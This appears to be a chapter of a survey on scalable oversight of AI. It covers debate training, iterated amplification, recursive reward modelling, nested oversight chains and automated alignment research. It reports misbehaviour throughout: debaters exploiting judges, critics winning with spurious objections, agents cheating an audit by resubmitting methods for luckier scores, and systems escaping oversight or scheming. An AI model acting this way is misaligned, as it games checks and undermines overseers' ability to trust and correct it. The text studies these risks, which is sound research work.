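Most of these experiments did not train the debaters against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them this way, on mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A smaller model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If a share r of the votes went to Alice, she received a reward of r and Bob received 1 − r. The comparison run trained Alice without Bob.

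Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, as in the earlier experiments on overoptimisation. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Adding Bob also raised her peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the correct answers. Preventing the fall in accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

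The researchers got these results only after they limited how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop Bob from explaining a complicated objection. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Developers can easily notice a critic that wins nearly every time, but a subtler exploit might show up only when someone compares the verdicts with the correct answers, which developers won't have for the questions where they most need debate.

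### Yudkowsky and Irving

Geoffrey Irving, who helped write the original proposal and both later theoretical papers, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), published in November, records their exchange. They opened by taking turns stating beliefs, each raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected *superalignment*, which means aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

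The experiments can't settle this, because in all of them the researchers knew the right answers and none of the debaters was far beyond every human expert. Yudkowsky's claim is also partly about institutions. Even if a debate method came with a proof, its developers would still have to make sure the proof's assumptions held and notice when the debaters started exploiting the judge.

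## Amplifying the overseer step by step

*Amplification* makes the overseer more capable by giving it helpers, more time or a way to divide the work, whereas debate leaves the judge as weak as before and relies on two strong systems to expose each other's mistakes. A tax inspector who could never audit a large bank alone might manage it with forty assistants. If the assistants are AI systems, the inspector can work with them to train better ones, and then use those to audit something bigger.

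### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training loop called *iterated amplification*. The loop involves a person, H, and an AI assistant, X, which at first answers at random. Each round has four steps.

1. *H splits a question.* If the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, H might ask what each would cost, whom each would serve badly and what could go wrong.

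2. *Copies of X answer the parts.* Each copy works on one subquestion.

3. *H combines the answers.* H weighs them up and answers the original question. H and the copies together form a more able system, Amplify(X).

4. *Training updates X.* X learns to predict the answer that Amplify(X) gave, without splitting the question. The new X supplies the copies for the next round.

In the first rounds the copies are no help, so H can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned to answer those, H can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. X then learns to answer the harder ones too, and so on. To save H's time, Christiano and his co-authors also train a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers.

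AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar loop, in which a network learned to imitate its own slower search, but the rules of Go determined who had won. In iterated amplification, nothing outside the loop determines whether an answer is right. The standard is implicit in how H splits questions and combines answers. It includes value judgements, such as how much extra delay is acceptable for a cheaper railway. X is supposed to learn this standard while it learns to answer questions.

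The loop makes progress only if H and several copies of X do better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. If ten copies together are 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another if the task requires it, and H doesn't have to manage the office politics that a team of people might have.

### HCH and recursive reward modelling

Christiano's name for the idealised limit of this process is *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is a person who answers a question with the help of copies of the same arrangement:

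HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, given HCH's answers to H's subquestions.

Each subquestion therefore goes to another copy of H, who can also ask subquestions. If each copy asks ten subquestions and the process stops six levels below the top, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111 copies of H. Nobody could hire a team this large, but X might learn to approximate its answers.

HCH is a useful way to ask what amplification could achieve if training worked perfectly. A million copies of a patient person could check a million invoices, and perhaps work through a textbook that none of them had read. But if H has a consistent blind spot, every copy shares it, so adding more copies does not help.

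*Recursive reward modelling* applies the same idea to judging work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose training an initial system, A₁, with a reward model learned from human ratings. A₁ then helps people judge the work of a more capable system, A₂, which later helps them judge A₃.

Suppose people want to train a system to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so they could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant for each one separately. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager only has to judge the people directly below them.

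The method assumes that judging results is easier than producing them, a condition that the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also states. Leike and colleagues accept that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be as hard as finding it. They expect that also asking for an explanation would usually make judging the easier task again. The debates about physics give reason to doubt this, because a long explanation can contain a flaw that nobody can find.

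The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If they check the novel's plot, prose and characters but don't check for plagiarism, training may produce a system that copies other people's books. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the list of checks and another look for omissions, which helps if the second system notices what the first one missed.

### Can people split hard questions?

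Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle, with a simple program in place of H. One puzzle used a permutation, which can be pictured as a rule that tells the person in each of 64 seats where to move next. Suppose everyone follows the rule 40 times. To find where the person in seat x ends up, the program can ask where that person is after 20 moves, and then where someone who starts from there is after 20 more:

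σ⁴⁰(x) = σ²⁰(σ²⁰(x)),

where σ is the rule. The program itself can look up only one move at a time. With those lookups alone it can work out two or three moves. Once X has learned to answer such questions, the program can use it to work out four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and eventually 63.

X learned all five puzzles nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable and efficient when there is a good way to split the questions, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't provide evidence that people can split interesting real questions.

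In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a more realistic task, summarising whole books. Their GPT-3 models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel, so the team cut each book into passages. A model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until there was a single summary of the book. At each level, people wrote summaries or compared two of the model's, looking only at the text the model had been given. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read the whole book.

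For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a six and more than 15% a five, but on average rated them well below human-written summaries. They also rated summaries of whole books lower than summaries at any single level, because a mistake at one level carries over to the next.

Some mistakes came from splitting the books into passages. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may become important only 200 pages later. Resentment may build through dozens of incidents, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary.

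Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody has to split one up like this any more. But the same difficulty arises with anything too large for the overseer to take in, such as the roughly one billion words of transcripts from OpenAI's agents. An investigator who sees only a summary of each transcript could miss a plan that the agents had spread across hundreds of them.

### Keeping the goals and staying competitive

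X learns to match Amplify(X)'s answers, but not necessarily the reasoning behind them. Christiano and colleagues point out that X may solve the task in a totally different way from H. They consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient.

It also threatens goal reliability. Like the agent in the maze with red doors, X could match every training answer while pursuing a different goal. For example, it might have learned to say whatever H would approve of, which gives the same answers as honesty wherever H judges well. The five puzzles could not test this, because each question had one right answer and involved no value judgements.

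*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a safeguard in which the amplified overseer also inspects the model at intervals during training. This overseer should be somewhat more able than the model, because it is a person who can use the model. But if the model has already acquired the wrong goals, the person is relying on a helper that has those goals. The inspection is therefore much more convincing if people also have an independent way to look inside the model.

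Each stage also has to remain competitive with systems trained in other ways. Leike and colleagues list this as a requirement because developers will be tempted to build unaligned systems if aligned ones cost more or perform worse. Doubling the computation for each question, as in the puzzle experiments, would probably be tolerable. Wu and colleagues' method even set a record on an existing test of book summaries.

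Staying competitive may be harder when nobody can follow the reasons for the best answer. Suppose an AI system designs a better particle accelerator and justifies it with incomprehensible physics. If the overseer rejects such designs, it gives up some that would have worked, and a competitor who builds them and sees what happens may get ahead. Accepting them means trusting the system without a check.

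### When errors build up

Suppose ten systems in turn each help to oversee the next, and each step has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor if the previous steps have succeeded. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

For a ten-step chain to have a 99% chance of success, each step needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/10), or about 99.9%. Each step can then fail only about once in a thousand tries, instead of once in twenty.

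This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because the 95% already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If 95% is instead each step's success rate considered separately, the chain's chance of success depends on how the failures are related. If one shared safety test determines whether all ten steps succeed, they succeed or fail together, and the chain has a 95% chance. If no two steps fail together, the ten 5% failure chances add up to 50%, so the chain has a 50% chance. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a chain safer than the simple calculation implies, but they also make early successes less reassuring if the shared test works on weak systems and stops working on strong ones.

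Later correction would make a large difference. Suppose each step still has a 5% chance of introducing a fault, but also a 50% chance of repairing one that it inherits. If p is the chance that the current system is sound, the chance for the next one is

0.95p + 0.5(1 − p).

This settles at about 91% and stays there however long the chain becomes. But the calculation assumes that the fault does no irreversible harm before somebody repairs it, and that an unsound system doesn't prevent the repair. A system that is bad at arithmetic may cooperate with attempts to fix it, but a system with the wrong goals may not. Repairs are more dependable if they come from outside the chain, for example from people who can observe the results.

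Errors can grow faster in iterated amplification, because each answer depends on several others. If H needs three right subanswers and each has a 99% chance of being right, H's answer has a 97% chance of being right. An answer that depends on three answers like H's has a 91% chance. With five levels, the answer to the original question depends on 3⁵ = 243 subanswers at the bottom level, and its chance of being right is under 9%.

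H could ask each subquestion three times and take the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would cut the error rate for each subquestion from 1% to 0.03%, and H's answer would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate would then fall from level to level. Three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, though, so H would have to word the question differently each time or use different models.

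In the permutation puzzle, accuracy fell slightly with each additional level, but the model still learned. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow or shrink in recursive reward modelling. They suggested using groups of systems and training some of them to look for mistakes.

### How many steps should an overseer take?

A chain can have many small steps or a few large ones. Each small step is easier, but more steps mean more chances to fail. Engels compares them by giving each system a rating for general ability and two more for each game, one as the overseer and one as the system that tries to escape oversight. In this model, a game rating is flat until a system is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and becomes flat again when more ability no longer helps. The slope is the number of points that one point of general ability adds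 to the game rating.

In *nested oversight*, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates are 51.7% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. These estimates already assume nested oversight with the best number of steps for each game, and they fall as the gap grows. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

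The best number of steps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose both slopes are 1, so one point of general ability adds one point to either game rating. Let G be the final system's lead over the first overseer in general ability, and D its lead in the game itself. With n equal steps, the overseen system's lead at each step is

L = D − G + G/n,

and by the Elo formula the whole chain succeeds with probability

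[1 / (1 + 10^(L/400))]ⁿ.

The table gives the results when G is 400.

| Steps | Final system 400 points ahead in the game | Final system level in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |

If the final system is also 400 points ahead in the game, using two steps reduces its lead to 200 points at each step. The overseer then has a 24% chance of succeeding at each step but only about a 6% chance (0.24²) of succeeding at both, so one big step is better.

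In the other case, the game favours the overseer enough to give it an even chance against a system 400 points above it in general ability. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each one and has a 76% chance of success each time, or 58% overall. A third step lowers the overall chance. Extra steps therefore help only if the overseer has an advantage over equally able systems, and designing oversight methods that provide this advantage may matter more than finding the ideal number of steps.

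Engels's team calculated these results by having models play single steps, not complete chains, and assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The overseen models were also following instructions to misbehave, and a system with its own reasons for misbehaving might act differently. Developers would also have to succeed at this process every time they built a more capable system. With a 1% risk of permanent failure each time, the chance of avoiding it falls to one half after 69 rounds.

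### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

The ratings don't explain how an overseer could have good reason to trust its successor. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied an abstract version of this problem, which they called *Vingean reflection* after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If an agent could predict everything a cleverer successor would do, it could do those things itself, and the successor would not be cleverer. The agent therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor, without knowing its individual actions. The amateur chess player likewise expects his engine to win without knowing how, but he can rely on the results of previous games.

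Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that an action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. Since it can't examine every future action, it would like to prove in T that, for any action,

if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out even this seemingly modest confidence in one's own reasoning for any consistent system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. According to the theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T also proves P. An agent that could prove the general statement about safety could therefore prove that every action is safe, including actions that obviously aren't, which would make its proofs worthless.

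One way around this is to let the agent use a stronger system than its successor. The agent could add to T the assumption that T's proofs are reliable, then approve a successor that uses only T. But that successor could approve only a successor with a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such assumptions can approve a chain of ten successors, each using a weaker system than the last. Fallenstein and Soares described partial ways to avoid this decline but no complete solution.

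The theorem doesn't prevent people from trusting current AI systems, because nobody approves them by this kind of proof. Engineers rely on tests and probabilities, and 99.9% confidence in each step would be enough for most purposes. But somebody has to work out whether the evidence justifies 99.9% confidence or only 95%, and in the chains that developers now propose, AI systems would do more and more of that work.

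### AI systems that do alignment research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain. Copies of one AI system work with human researchers on aligning the next, and estimate the probability that it is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the research at each stage.

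AI systems can already do parts of this when tests measure success. In the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, agents found better ways to train a strong model on a weak teacher's labels. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced specific safety failures, such as political bias, with little human help.

The broadest test so far came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, leaking private information and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods for a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. The agents saw the model's scores on three to five public tests, but not the test questions. They were not allowed to copy behaviour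 from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy, the lowest figure, and 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward, the highest. They also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure for each failure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

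They also tried one step of a chain, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This early version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

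This is impressive for so little data, but it is an easy version of the step. The two models had nearly equal scores on a general index of ability, 156 and 158. Sonnet 5 had optimised the same kind of audit score that the researchers reported, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning. An audit of ten known failures would also miss any failure that nobody had thought to test for.

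Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating produced a method the researchers reported as their best. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

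Bowkis and colleagues worry about research for which no such tests exist. They describe *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an experiment on a weak, harmless model implies about a strong one. Researchers can't safely check the answer by giving a possibly dangerous system real power and seeing what it does.

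If people train AI researchers on flawed human judgements of such tasks, the AI researchers will learn to make mistakes that people don't notice. This can happen even if none of the systems is scheming. Some of these may be mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and thereby reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds, but might never think to check for it.

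Even correct research can lead to a wrong conclusion if researchers combine it badly. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that the next system is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is about 33%.

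Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same parameters and training. They can also write papers much faster than people can work out how the papers depend on one another. Splitting up the assessment doesn't solve this, because someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and combining the judgements requires knowing which errors they share. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

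They suggest getting some ground truth by testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and on finished research that a model has not seen. They argue about how automated research could fail but do not measure how often it does. Their argument is compatible with Anthropic's results, since Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing tests partly to avoid depending on fallible human judgement.

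Christiano, who helped to invent iterated amplification, now thinks that much depends on this kind of research. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduces a November 2026 interview with him. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving, when there may be little time to check their work. In the interview, Christiano gives roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

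The overall odds could still be even or better, despite his view of the individual approaches. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But the failures may not be independent, because most of these approaches rely at some point on a person or an AI system recognising good work. Developers would also have to know which approach had worked before relying on it.
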